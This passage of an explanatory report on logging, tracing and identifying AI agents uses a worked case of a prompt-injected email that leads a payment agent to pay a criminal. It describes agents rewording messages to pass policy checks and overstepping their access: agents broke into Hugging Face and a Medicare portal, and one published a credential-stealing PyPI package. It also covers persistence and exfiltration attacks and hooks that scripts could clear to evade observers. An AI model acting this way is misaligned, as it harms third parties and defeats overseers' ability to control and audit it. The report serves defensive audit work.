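│     └─ chat example-model
│          gen_ai.output.messages =
│            summary with account 7731              opt-in
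│
├─ chat example-model
│
├─ execute_tool send_payment
│    gen_ai.tool.name = send_payment
│    gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_58
│    gen_ai.tool.call.arguments =
│      {"amount": 4200, "account": "7731"}          opt-in
│    gen_ai.tool.call.result =
│      {"status": "accepted"}                       opt-in
│
└─ chat example-model
```

When the supplier complains, an investigator can start at the payment and work backwards. The payment's arguments show that the money went to account 7731. The investigator searches the trace for that number and finds it in the sub-agent's summary, then in the result of `read_email`, where the hidden text is visible. The list of approved invoices shows no change of bank, so the email is the only source for the new account.

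Without the opt-in attributes, the tree has the same structure but doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. The investigator would know that a sub-agent opened some emails, that a payment followed, and that no step reported an error. A run in which every payment went to the right place would produce the same tree.

Even the full version requires some inference. The branches show which operation started which, but the two spans that matter most here, the email and the payment, lie on different branches. The tree doesn't record that the account number passed from one to the other, so the investigator has to work it out from the matching digits. That is easy with an account number, but it would be much harder if the email had only persuaded the agent to pay a genuine supplier early. The tree also has no attribute for Dana or for the approval behind the payment.

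### Sampling

A run's trace may be missing, because busy applications can produce more spans than their owners want to pay to store, and many teams keep only a sample of traces. OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default. When a team lowers the share, the software usually decides whether to keep each trace when its first span opens. The final part of `traceparent` passes that decision to other services, which normally follow it, so a trace is usually kept or dropped as a whole.

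The first span of Dana's run opens before the agent has read any emails. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply when a span opens, in case a sampling rule needs them. For an agent running in the same process, these are the operation, the provider and the requested model. They would be the same in a run that paid everyone correctly.

If the firm keeps one trace in ten, there is a 90% chance that Dana's is gone. This may not trouble the agent's developers, who need only one trace to find the fault. If the same trick had worked in 12 separate runs, the chance that at least one trace survived would be about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). But for each of the 12 suppliers asking about a missing payment, the chance that the firm could explain it would still be only one in ten.

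A collector can instead hold a trace until the run ends and then decide whether to keep it. Teams often use this method to keep every trace that contains an error, but that rule would not keep Dana's. A better rule for her firm would keep every trace with a `send_payment` span. However, the collector has to hold all the earlier spans until the payment happens, and an agent may work for hours, while a web request takes less than a second.

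Sampling doesn't have to remove the content. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation call the upload hook regardless of the sampling decision, so the emails and the payment request could remain in the firm's restricted storage even if the spans are dropped. Dropping a span also drops its reference to the content, so the hook would have to store the trace identifier and the time with each piece of text. Otherwise the firm might have the malicious email but no way to connect it to the payment.

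## What should the record of a tool call contain?

Anyone investigating Dana's run will spend most of their time on the payment, so that call needs the fullest record. The span in the trace above held its name, identifier, arguments and result. A fuller record might look like this, again with invented values:

```
call_id:       call_58
requested_by:  model response resp_204
tool:          send_payment, version 2.1
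server:        payments.internal
proposed:      {"amount": 4200, "account": "7731"}
executed:      {"amount": 4200, "account": "7731",
                "currency": "GBP"}
check:         allowed, no rule applied
attempt:       1
started:       09:14:07.220
ended:         09:14:08.945
outcome:       completed
result:        {"status": "accepted"}
error:         none
```

### What each field answers

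- The call identifier connects a request to its result. One model response can request several calls, and their results may come back in a different order. If the agent had made two payments of £4,200 and one had failed, nobody could tell which one without an identifier.
- The tool's name and version show which code ran. If the firm has since added a check to its payment tool, an investigator needs the version to know whether the check existed in March. OpenTelemetry has attributes for a tool's name, type and description, but its tool span has none for the version. The description matters too, because the model chooses tools by reading it, and Ezell and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide a prompt injection there.
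- The server shows where the call went. Two servers can offer tools with the same name, and without this field the firm may not know whose logs to ask for.
- The exact arguments show what the agent asked the tool to do, including the account number in Dana's case.
- The start and end times put events in order. They show whether the agent read the email before it paid, and they help the firm find the matching entry in the bank's records.
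- The result shows what the tool told the agent. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, a set of agent traces with every error marked by hand, include invented tool outputs among the errors agents make. Nobody can spot an invented result without the real one. If the scaffold shortened the result before the model saw it, the record should say so.
- The error shows what kind of failure occurred. Deshpande and colleagues separate rate limits, failed logins, missing resources and faults in the service itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out such causes before blaming the agent, because a broken dependency or a permission mismatch can make a correct action look faulty.
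- The attempt number shows whether a call was a retry. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a research agent that kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments and getting the same error. Each call on its own looked like an ordinary failure.
- The model output that requested the call shows who chose the arguments. Without it, a bug in the scaffold that substitutes the wrong account looks the same as a model that an email has deceived.

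### Proposed, executed, blocked and failed calls

If a log has only one entry per call, it can be hard to distinguish four things: a call the model proposed, a call the scaffold rewrote or added default values to before running it, a call that a rule or a person blocked before it ran, and a call that ran and failed.

In the record above, the scaffold added only the currency. Suppose instead that the firm had built its payment tool so that the model supplied a supplier's name and the scaffold looked up the account. A wrong account number would then point to an error in the firm's supplier database, not a mistake by the model. An investigator with only the executed call would probably blame the model, and one with only the proposed call would not see an account number.

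Blocked calls are easy to leave out because they have no effect. If the firm had stopped payments to unknown accounts but left blocked calls out of its log, it would have kept its money without learning that a criminal's email had reached its agent. The email would have stayed in Dana's mailbox, where the agent could read it again on its next run.

An agent may also change its approach after being blocked. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether it passed the check the first time or the agent reworded it to get around the policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would also have developers log plans that the agent considered and rejected.

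Failed calls can reveal an attacker's early attempts, as David C pointed out. A failed call may still have had an effect; for example, a bank can complete a payment after the agent has stopped waiting for a reply.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample audit record for requests between agents, with an outcome field that can be completed, failed or rejected. That is a good start, but Dana's firm would also need to know whether its own rule or the bank rejected a payment.

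The scaffold should also write one entry before each call runs and another when the call succeeds or fails. The first entry survives if the scaffold crashes halfway through. Yu's sample code writes the first entry and one for failure but none for success, so a lone first entry could mean either that the payment went through or that the scaffold crashed. Similarly, the scaffold should record when no rule applied, because an empty field could also mean that nobody recorded the check.

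Keeping this record need not slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues found that checking each call before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a call to a language model often takes seconds.

### Shells, browsers and code interpreters

A payment tool does one kind of thing, so its arguments describe the action fairly well. General-purpose tools are harder to log. A shell runs any command the model types, a code interpreter runs any program it writes, and a browser lets the model use any website. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that altered the system until the computer was unusable. An entry reading only "ran a command" would do little to help the owner work out what the agent had changed.

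| What the log keeps | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Command string | The exact command the model wrote | The contents of any script it runs, and the programs that script starts |
| Script | The steps the model intended | The data the script read, and which branches it took |
| Screenshot | What was visible at one moment | Addresses behind links, hidden text, anything off screen |
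| Page events | The order of clicks, typing and page loads | What the pages showed |

A script can be better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. In one trace from *TRAIL*, the agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the task. For a browser, records of page events and page contents complement each other. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked experts to explain failed runs, and the experts had to revisit websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. A site may have changed by then, so a saved copy of the page would be safer.

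When an agent runs a shell command, the main thing missing from the record is what the command sets off. Zheng and colleagues tested this on an agent they had asked to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which led it to read the machine's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server. The harmful command looked like a step in the build. Their tool records activity in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file or a network connection. It captured 521 events and merged them into 37 that ran from the first visit to the page to the theft. It slowed three coding tasks by between 0.4% and 4.9%, though the researchers ran each task only three times.

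AgentSight also reads the agent's traffic with the model. To connect an action to the model's output, it checks which program started which, whether the action came within about half a second, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attack that defeats these checks. The agent adds an entry to the machine's scheduler, which later starts a program that gives an outsider control. The agent's own log shows it creating the entry but misses the later program. The system's log shows the program and the connection but lacks the request, which a reader would need to judge whether the entry was legitimate. A file links the two, and the program may start hours after the agent writes it. So a log of shell commands should at least keep the contents of any file that a command writes and the machine will later run.

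### Do these records help people find the fault?

Researchers have tested whether language models can read the log of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. They defined the faulty step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

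*TRAIL* has 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, with 841 marked errors. A model has to find each error and classify it. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did both correctly for 11% of errors, and scores fell as traces grew longer.

Results have improved since, though less on long logs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% accuracy in identifying the step responsible for a failure on the automatically generated part of Who&When, where logs are short. Part of the gain came from giving the model a structured log instead of a raw transcript, which supports keeping tool names, arguments and results in separate fields. On *TRAIL*, which has longer logs, *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 14.3% in a single pass and 20.7% after three more prompts to look for evidence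 it had not yet read. Raj and colleagues think models settle too early on a plausible cause. They note that human investigators also needed repeated passes through more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that each pass turned up something new.

These scores show how hard logs are to read, but not which fields matter. Two later benchmarks test that by removing fields and measuring how much performance drops. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 220 failures, recorded with all of each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Its method found the faulty step 30% of the time with the full record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the system.

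Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, generated runs with a fault much like Dana's. An agent has to update a certain record, such as an order. Early in the run, one step picks a reference that is valid but points to a different record. Every later step works properly, and the wrong record gets updated. Zhu and Pu showed five models the same runs with different fields removed:

- With the full record, the models found the faulty step between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did best.
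- With tool names, arguments and statuses but no results or other content, they still noticed nearly every failure. They found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time, and almost always blamed the later update.
- Without the reference that the faulty step had chosen, no model ever found the step.
- Without tool inputs, results and changes of state, they still found it at least 81% of the time.

The third result follows partly from how the test was designed. Zhu and Pu made the faulty runs in pairs that become identical once the chosen reference is removed, so no reader could then tell them apart. The runs are also artificial. On 218 failures from Chen and colleagues, the five models found the faulty step 10% to 24% of the time with the content and never without it, but that test removed all the content at once.

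Still, the pattern fits Dana's case. The arguments of the payment call show that the money went to the wrong account, but the error occurred earlier, when the sub-agent put the new bank details in its summary. An investigator with complete payment records alone would probably blame the payment step, as the models did. Call records are enough to establish what the agent did, but explaining it also requires the model output behind each call and what the model had read.

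A gap in the log can also lead a model to give a confident wrong answer. Zhu and Pu gave the models records that fitted two different causes equally well and told them to say if the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single cause every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 12.5% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the verdict "unresolved" in such cases.

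### Secrets and bulky results

OpenTelemetry makes recording exact arguments and results opt-in because of privacy and storage concerns. A shell command may include a password, as may a list of page events if the agent typed one. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. Results are also long. The research traces in *TRAIL* average about 287,000 tokens, and the longest has 7.5 million.

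Masking replaces a sensitive value with something less revealing, and what it loses depends on the replacement:

- A fixed label such as "[removed]" hides the value completely. Nobody could check Dana's payment against the supplier list, or tell whether two payments went to the same account.
- The last four digits would usually show that the account was not the supplier's, but the bank would need the full number to trace the money.
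- A keyed hash, which only someone with a secret key can compute, would let the firm check the account against its list without storing the number. The key matters because account numbers are short enough for an attacker to try them all.

Passwords and access keys are easier to handle because an investigator hardly ever needs their values. The record can name the credential and leave out its value.

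Truncating a long result to its beginning loses the error messages that many programs print last, and keeping only the two ends loses the middle. The model may have acted on the missing part, so the record should at least give the result's original length and mark where it was cut. Otherwise a reader may mistake the fragment for the whole result and conclude that the agent ignored a warning it never saw or invented a figure it had read.

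## How can the record show what changed outside the agent?

The call record from Dana's run shows that the agent asked the bank to send £4,200 to account 7731 and that the bank replied "accepted". A bank can accept a payment and reject it an hour later, so this record doesn't show whether any money moved. Someone has to record the effect of the call as well as the call.

### Why a logged call does not prove an effect

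A tool call can return a success code even if only part of the change goes through. Suppose the payment tool sent invoices to the bank in batches. If the bank accepted a batch of 12 and later rejected two because the suppliers' accounts had closed, the log would show one successful call even though two suppliers hadn't been paid.

An action that times out may still succeed, such as a payment that goes through after the scaffold has stopped waiting. The log should record the result as "outcome unknown", and the scaffold should check with the bank before it tries the payment again.

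A script can also start programs that the scaffold does not detect. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing which program touched which file, lists sources of activity that can be missing from the application's own trace: scripts that an agent creates as it works, direct requests to the operating system and programs left running in the background.

### What to record about an effect

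A record of the payment's effect might look like this, with invented values:

```
effect_of:     call_58
our_ref:       PAY-3306
bank_ref:      TX-90417
before:        balance £61,300
               7731 not a saved payee
after:         balance £57,100
               7731 is a saved payee
reversible:    by recall, while the money is
               still in the account
history:       16 March   accepted
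               16 March   settled
               27 April   recall requested
               1 May      recall refused
```

Ezell and colleagues ask for a record of the state before and after an action, which can reveal changes that nobody requested. Here the payment also saved the criminal's account as a payee, which could make the next payment to it look routine. But reading the state takes extra calls, and a large database is too big to copy each time. Someone else may also change the state between the two readings. If a colleague paid the rent in the same minute, the drop in the balance would no longer match Dana's payment.

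The bank's reference is easy to store and lets the firm ask about this exact payment. But after a timeout the firm has no bank reference, so the scaffold should create its own before the call and send it with the payment. The firm can then ask the bank whether it has a payment with that reference, and a bank that supports such references can refuse a duplicate.

Whether a change can be undone affects how urgently someone needs to look at it. The field should give the method for undoing the change and any time limit, not just a yes or no, because the chance to undo a change often runs out. Dana's firm might have recovered the money on the first afternoon, but the money had probably gone by the time the supplier complained.

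The record has to stay open after the run ends so that later effects can be added. If a recall is refused in March, after the run is over, the scaffold can't log the refusal, so another program or person has to add it and link it to the original call.

### Where to write the record

Five parties or programs could write the record. One is a gateway, a program that sits between agents and their tools and passes on each call.

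| Written by | What it covers | What it misses | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | What it reports doing, and why | Whatever it overlooks, misreads or invents | "Paid every approved invoice" |
| Scaffold | The calls it runs and the replies | What a program does after it starts, and anything after the reply | Account 7731, "accepted" |
| Gateway | Calls from every agent that uses it | Calls that take another route, such as a web request from a shell | The same call and reply |
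| Operating system | Programs, files and connections on one machine | The request behind an action, and changes on other machines | A connection to the payment server |
| Tool provider | The change in its own system, and what happened to it later | Why the agent asked, and what it did elsewhere | Money sent, and where |

The best place to record changes depends on where they happen. A coding agent mostly changes files on the machine it runs on, so the operating system can record most of its effects. For Dana's agent, the operating system's record adds little, and the bank's record matters most. The firm can get its own transactions from the bank, but other tool providers may keep fewer records or decline to share them.

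Operating system records also need context from the agent, and they are numerous. When Zheng and colleagues traced six coding agents working together, 3,153 events remained even after their software merged related ones.

### Checking the agent's own account

In the Agent Execution Record, the agent reports its own steps. Vispute and Kadam therefore add three observers that run outside the agent:

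- A proxy around each MCP server logs every request and response.
- A hook in the shell logs each command and its arguments before the command runs.
- A background program logs every file that anyone creates, changes or deletes in the agent's working directories.

The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them. After the run, a script called the reconciler compares them with the steps the agent reported. If a call appears only in the observers' logs, the agent left it out. If a call appears only in the agent's account, the agent may have invented it. The reconciler also checks whether the tool names and inputs match. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent reports searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn.

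The result is a fidelity score between 0 and 1 with five parts: the coverage of MCP calls, the coverage of shell commands, the share of matching tool names, and the rates of invented and hidden calls. The reconciler also checks whether inputs match, but that check is not one of the five parts. If the score uses only these parts, the Montreal error might not lower it.

The observers can miss activity too. The shell hook would log a Python script as a single command, so a connection that the script opened to an outside server could be missing from all three logs. Vispute and Kadam state that the agent cannot disable the hook, but bash, the shell they use, normally lets a script clear this type of hook, and they report no test in which an agent tried.

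The Agent Execution Record has no published fidelity scores yet. The planned evaluation covers the average score, the types of mismatch and whether the score changes as investigations become more complex. It also includes expert ratings of the stated intent of 50 sampled steps. The only figures so far are storage estimates for a hypothetical ten-step investigation. The record would take about 25 to 130 KB, compared with 560 KB for a system that saves the agent's whole state at each step.

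Dana's agent called the payment tool with account 7731, and an accurate steps file would list that call. Even a perfect score would mean only that the agent reported its calls correctly, so the firm would still need to ask the bank where the money went.

### Effects after the agent has stopped

An agent can leave a file that another program runs hours later, as in the scheduler attack described in *AgentLoupe*. The tool tries to trace such effects by attaching a label to everything the agent touches:

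1. It reads the agent's traffic with the model on the agent's own machine, before encryption and after decryption, and gives each new prompt an identifier.
2. Any program that the agent starts inherits the identifier.
3. When a labelled program writes a file, the file gets the label.
4. A program that later opens or runs the file picks up the label, even if the agent has stopped and had no part in starting that program.

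Without limits, the labels would soon spread to much of the machine, so *AgentLoupe* starts a new identifier for each independent prompt and links it to the previous one.

The researchers staged two attacks. In the scheduler attack, the tool collected 165 log entries and traced the script's network connection, which in this test went only to the same machine, to the conversation in which the agent wrote the script. In the other attack, an agent in one session added a malicious instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. In a later session, an agent read the file and ran a hidden command in response to an ordinary request. The tool collected 126 entries and used the file to link the two sessions.

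This tracing slowed three coding tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, averaged over five runs each. AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues' tool, slowed the same tasks by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. The extra time may be worthwhile for an agent that can write files other programs will run, but the evidence is limited to two staged attacks. The researchers have not measured how often labels go missing or spread to unrelated activity. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but leave a direct comparison to future work.

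### Anthropic's security tests

Tracing on one machine cannot follow an effect onto someone else's computer, where some of the damage occurred in an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. After OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

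Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic found the incidents in test transcripts that had existed since the runs. It acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

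In one incident, a model extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Comparing the database before and after would probably have revealed nothing, because copying data doesn't change it. So a record of an agent's effects also has to list what the agent read and where it sent the data.

In another, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including one at a security company that scans packages for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. A log that ended with the successful upload would not have included any of this. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but removing it could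 not recover the credentials.

When scanners began installing the package, the model misidentified them as a scripted part of the exercise. If Anthropic had relied on the model to list the effects of its actions, the list might have described 15 real installations as simulated.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, too, the agent's developer discovered the access, and the owner of the system learned of it from the developer. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

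- 19 June: the agent breaks into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
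- 11 September: the agency's staff notice the email.
- 15 September: they confirm that the vulnerability exists.

The review found the breach within about eight weeks, and OpenAI took another four weeks to report it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

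OpenAI's email gives a fairly specific account of the effects. The model made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, which it then read back. A full record of the effects would also include where the test file was and whether the model had deleted it.

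OpenAI also wrote that its review found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or deleted data. This doesn't prove that neither happened, because a review of the agent's runs could cover only what those runs recorded. Services Australia would need its server's own logs, or a comparison with an earlier backup, to confirm that nothing else had changed.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during training tests. An alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it was not meant to. Kwon said this had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

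## How should the record identify the agent and the people it acts for?

When the supplier complains, Dana's firm can ask its bank who requested the £4,200 payment. The bank's log shows the time and the firm's credentials, which are the same for every payment the firm's software makes. To find out which agent sent this payment, and for whom, the firm needs identifiers in its own log.

### What an identifier can point to

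An identifier for "the agent" can refer to anything from a product used by thousands of firms to a single short task. The examples below are invented.

| Identifier for | Example | What shares it |
|---|---|---|
| A product | The software package behind the agent | Every firm that uses the package |
| A configured agent | `agent_payments` | Every run at Dana's firm |
| A running copy | `copy_07` | Everything that copy does until it stops |
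| A session | `conv_8812` | One conversation with Dana |
| A sub-agent | `copy_07/mail_3` | One search of Dana's mailbox |

The broad identifiers are useful when a fault affects every copy, but they can't show which run took a particular action. Suppose eight people in the finance office used the agent that morning, and the log recorded only `agent_payments` for each run. The payment would match all eight runs. The time might narrow the search, but two runs could have been sending payments in the same second. The firm also couldn't stop only the run that had read the malicious email. It would have to stop all eight or leave the misled one running.

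For this reason, Reid and colleagues want identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents. They also note that a firm may know which agent acted and still be unable to trace it to an accountable person. This can happen when an agent serves several people and the log doesn't record whose task it was doing. So if `copy_07` works for Dana at nine and a colleague at ten, the firm has to record the user for each task as well as the copy.

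*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the visibility paper, defines an "instance" as one user plus one history of interaction, which is roughly a chat session. Dana's run and her colleague's run would be separate instances even if the same program handled both. The paper suggests an identifier in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance, so that a reader can look up either.

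The record needs a rule for when to assign a new identifier. If Dana reopens a saved session, Chan, Kolt and colleagues would tentatively keep the old identifier, because the earlier exchange still affects how the agent behaves. If she regenerates an answer and continues from there, they would give the new branch its own identifier and link it to the original. An agent that runs for months may need different identifiers for different periods.

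Chan, Kolt and colleagues would also link each sub-agent to the agent that started it. In one hypothetical case, a user's agent starts many sub-agents, perhaps through different deployers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the user. The researchers accept that the police could probably trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also break a link by copying text from one session into another by hand.

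### Agent cards

*Visibility into AI Agents*, the earlier paper, leaves three choices to whoever designs an identifier:

- Which outputs carry it? An image could have a watermark, and a request to a bank could have an extra header. A firm might identify its agent when it buys something but not when it searches the web.
- Who can see it? For a payment, this could be the bank, the recipient or the company that runs the payment interface.
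- How specific is it? It could point to one agent, or show only that some AI agent was involved.

Besides the agent's tools, permissions and the companies behind it, Chan and colleagues suggest that the agent card could give test results, past incidents, how long the agent will run and how easily a person can step in. It could also say whether a user or another agent started it, and state both the goal the user set and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. The apparent goal can change during a run, as it did when Dana's agent read the email. Cards can also go out of date. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, its public safety documentation. A log should therefore keep a copy of the card as it stood at the time of the run, not just a link to it.

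The name can be confusing, because the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, also has "agent cards". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes these as a way to discover agents and read metadata about them. These cards may hold little of what an accident investigator would want.

A2A also identifies an agent by the web address of its card, according to *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026). If the firm moves the agent to another server, the address changes, and someone reading an old log can't tell whether the two addresses belong to the same agent. A random identifier, with the address in a separate field, avoids this.

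### Shared credentials

An agent needs a credential to use an outside system, and it is easiest to reuse an existing one. If Dana's agent used her login, the bank's log would show that Dana sent £4,200 at 09:14, as if she had typed the payment herself. If it used a service account, which is an account for software, the log would show that a program sent the money, but the firm's payroll software might use the same account. Neither entry would show which agent acted, and the first could get Dana blamed for a payment she never saw.

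Shared credentials also make it harder to shut an agent off. Cancelling Dana's login would lock her out of the bank, and cancelling the service account could stop the payroll.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from AI agent activity. The paper argues that an agent in regular use needs its own identity, with credentials that the firm can revoke. Reid and colleagues agree, and would enrol agents in the system that already manages staff accounts and permissions. They also want each agent to have a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. At Dana's firm, the owner might be the head of payment systems. Dana is only the user, so the log needs both names.

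### What identity products offer

*Law at the Speed of AI* lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID and WSO2 Agent Manager as available services that manage agents' identities and access from creation to retirement. Giving `agent_payments` its own account would separate it from Dana and from the payroll. But if the firm registered the agent only once, all eight runs that morning would share the account, so the scaffold would still have to record the run and the user.

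SPIFFE, a system that gives running programs their own identities, has a similar limit because its credentials identify the program but not the person it is working for. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, rates SPIFFE and a related effort called WIMSE as the most mature option for proving which program is making a request. SPIFFE checks the program itself before issuing a short-lived credential, which is much safer than using a password shared by every copy.

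The agent's identity may also fail to reach the tool. *AI Identity* notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately leaves identity out of its scope. A firm that connects its agent to tools through MCP therefore needs its own way to tell each tool's owner which agent is calling.

Reid and colleagues think mature standards can already close the gaps in tracing an agent to a person, while *AI Identity* is more pessimistic. Their positions are closer than they look, because Reid and colleagues discuss a single organisation that controls all its agents, while the weaknesses *AI Identity* describes appear when authority passes through several agents or between organisations. Dana's firm, for example, could fix its own log today, but it couldn't make its bank record the same identifiers.

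### Who the principals are, and who can vouch for them

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the law of agency, in which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". In Dana's case, the money and the system belong to the firm, so the firm is probably the main principal, and Dana is acting for it too. Surapani and colleagues use "principal" more broadly, to include agents and tools.

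The log should identify both the user and the deployer because their authority can differ. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may ask for something that the deployer forbids, and a deployer may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. The log should also identify the developer and the model provider, since they may have caused a fault or may hold records that the firm lacks.

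| Party | In Dana's case | Who can vouch for the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana | The firm's login system |
| Deployer | Dana's firm | The bank, which checked the firm when it opened the account |
| Developer of the agent software | A software company | The company, by signing each release |
| Model provider | The company that serves the model | The provider, if it signs its responses |
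| Running agent | `copy_07` | The system that started it |

No single source can fully identify the agent and the person it acts for. The login system can show that someone signed in to a user's account, but not that the user was at the keyboard. If the model provider doesn't cryptographically sign its responses, the firm has to rely on its own record of the address it called to show where they came from. The provider's name in a trace is weak evidence because it can be wrong.

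Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to abuse an agent's ID. An attacker could alter it on its way to the bank, forge a new one in the firm's name, or copy a genuine one and attach it to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and a digital signature exposes a forgery. Copying is harder to prevent because a copied signature is still valid, so the ID has to be bound to each output, for example by signing it together with the payment request.

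The scaffold should also attach the ID itself rather than leave this to the model, because a hidden instruction in an email could tell the model to give someone else's ID.

Even a valid ID can contain false information, because the bank has to trust whoever wrote it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that investigators who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise to find the flaw. They advise against treating an ID as the only or conclusive evidence.

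### Privacy

If people hand more of their work and personal business to agents, an agent's log becomes a record of its user. Dana's log would show when she started work, which suppliers she dealt with and how she phrased her requests. Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because everything they do passes through a deployer. An employer or a government could abuse that access.

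Chan and colleagues would match the amount of data collected to the risk. They cite the US futures regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size. By this reasoning, a log can justifiably name the user of a workplace payments agent, but probably not the user of an agent that suggests films. They would also let few people see whose data it is. Most readers would get totals or records without names, and an investigator would have to show a compelling need to see the rest, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

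Tracking across services is harder to deal with, because the property that allows it also makes an identifier useful. Chan, Kolt and colleagues criticise API tokens, the keys programs use to access a service, because the tokens can't identify an agent across services. If an agent starts sending spam, a common ID would let several websites report it to its deployer. But the same websites could also combine their records to track the agent, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across the web. An agent that runs for a long time could reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Companies or political groups might then target that agent with messages designed to influence what it buys or recommends.

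### Pseudonymous identifiers

A pseudonymous identifier refers to an agent or a person without revealing who it is, but someone holds the information needed to link the two. Dana's firm could go further and give each outside service a different pseudonym for the same run. The scaffold could compute a keyed hash of the run's identifier and the service's name, which might give `p-51c8` for the bank and `p-e07a` for the email service. When the bank asks about `p-51c8`, the firm recomputes the hash for the runs in its log until one matches. The bank and the email service can't link the two pseudonyms because they don't have the key.

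Websites dealing with a spamming agent would then have to go through its deployer to learn that it was the same agent on each site. That seems reasonable if the deployer answers, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that some deployers may not.

Even when records use pseudonyms, anyone with both services' records could match them by time, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help identify its user. Inside the firm, a pseudonym would do little to hide Dana if only eight people use the agent. The firm's key is also a target for attackers and for governments that want names. Deleting the key early would protect Dana, but it would leave the firm unable to answer the bank six weeks later.

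Dana's payment shows why pseudonyms are useful. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose that a bank pass the agent's ID to the other party to a transaction, which in this case is the thief, not the supplier. If the ID linked to a full agent card, the thief could learn which tools the agent had and who used it. A pseudonym would reveal almost nothing to the thief, and the bank could still give it to the firm.

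### Agents on private hardware

A user can run an agent on their own computer and leave out the identifier. They could also build an agent from several companies' models, and no single company would see enough to recognise it as an agent.

Chan and colleagues suggest that services could put pressure on such users. A bank could refuse agents without an identifier from a trusted deployer, and a company that rents out computers could ask its largest customers to show that their agents carry one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would rather services slow down for agents without identifiers than refuse them, and recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people.

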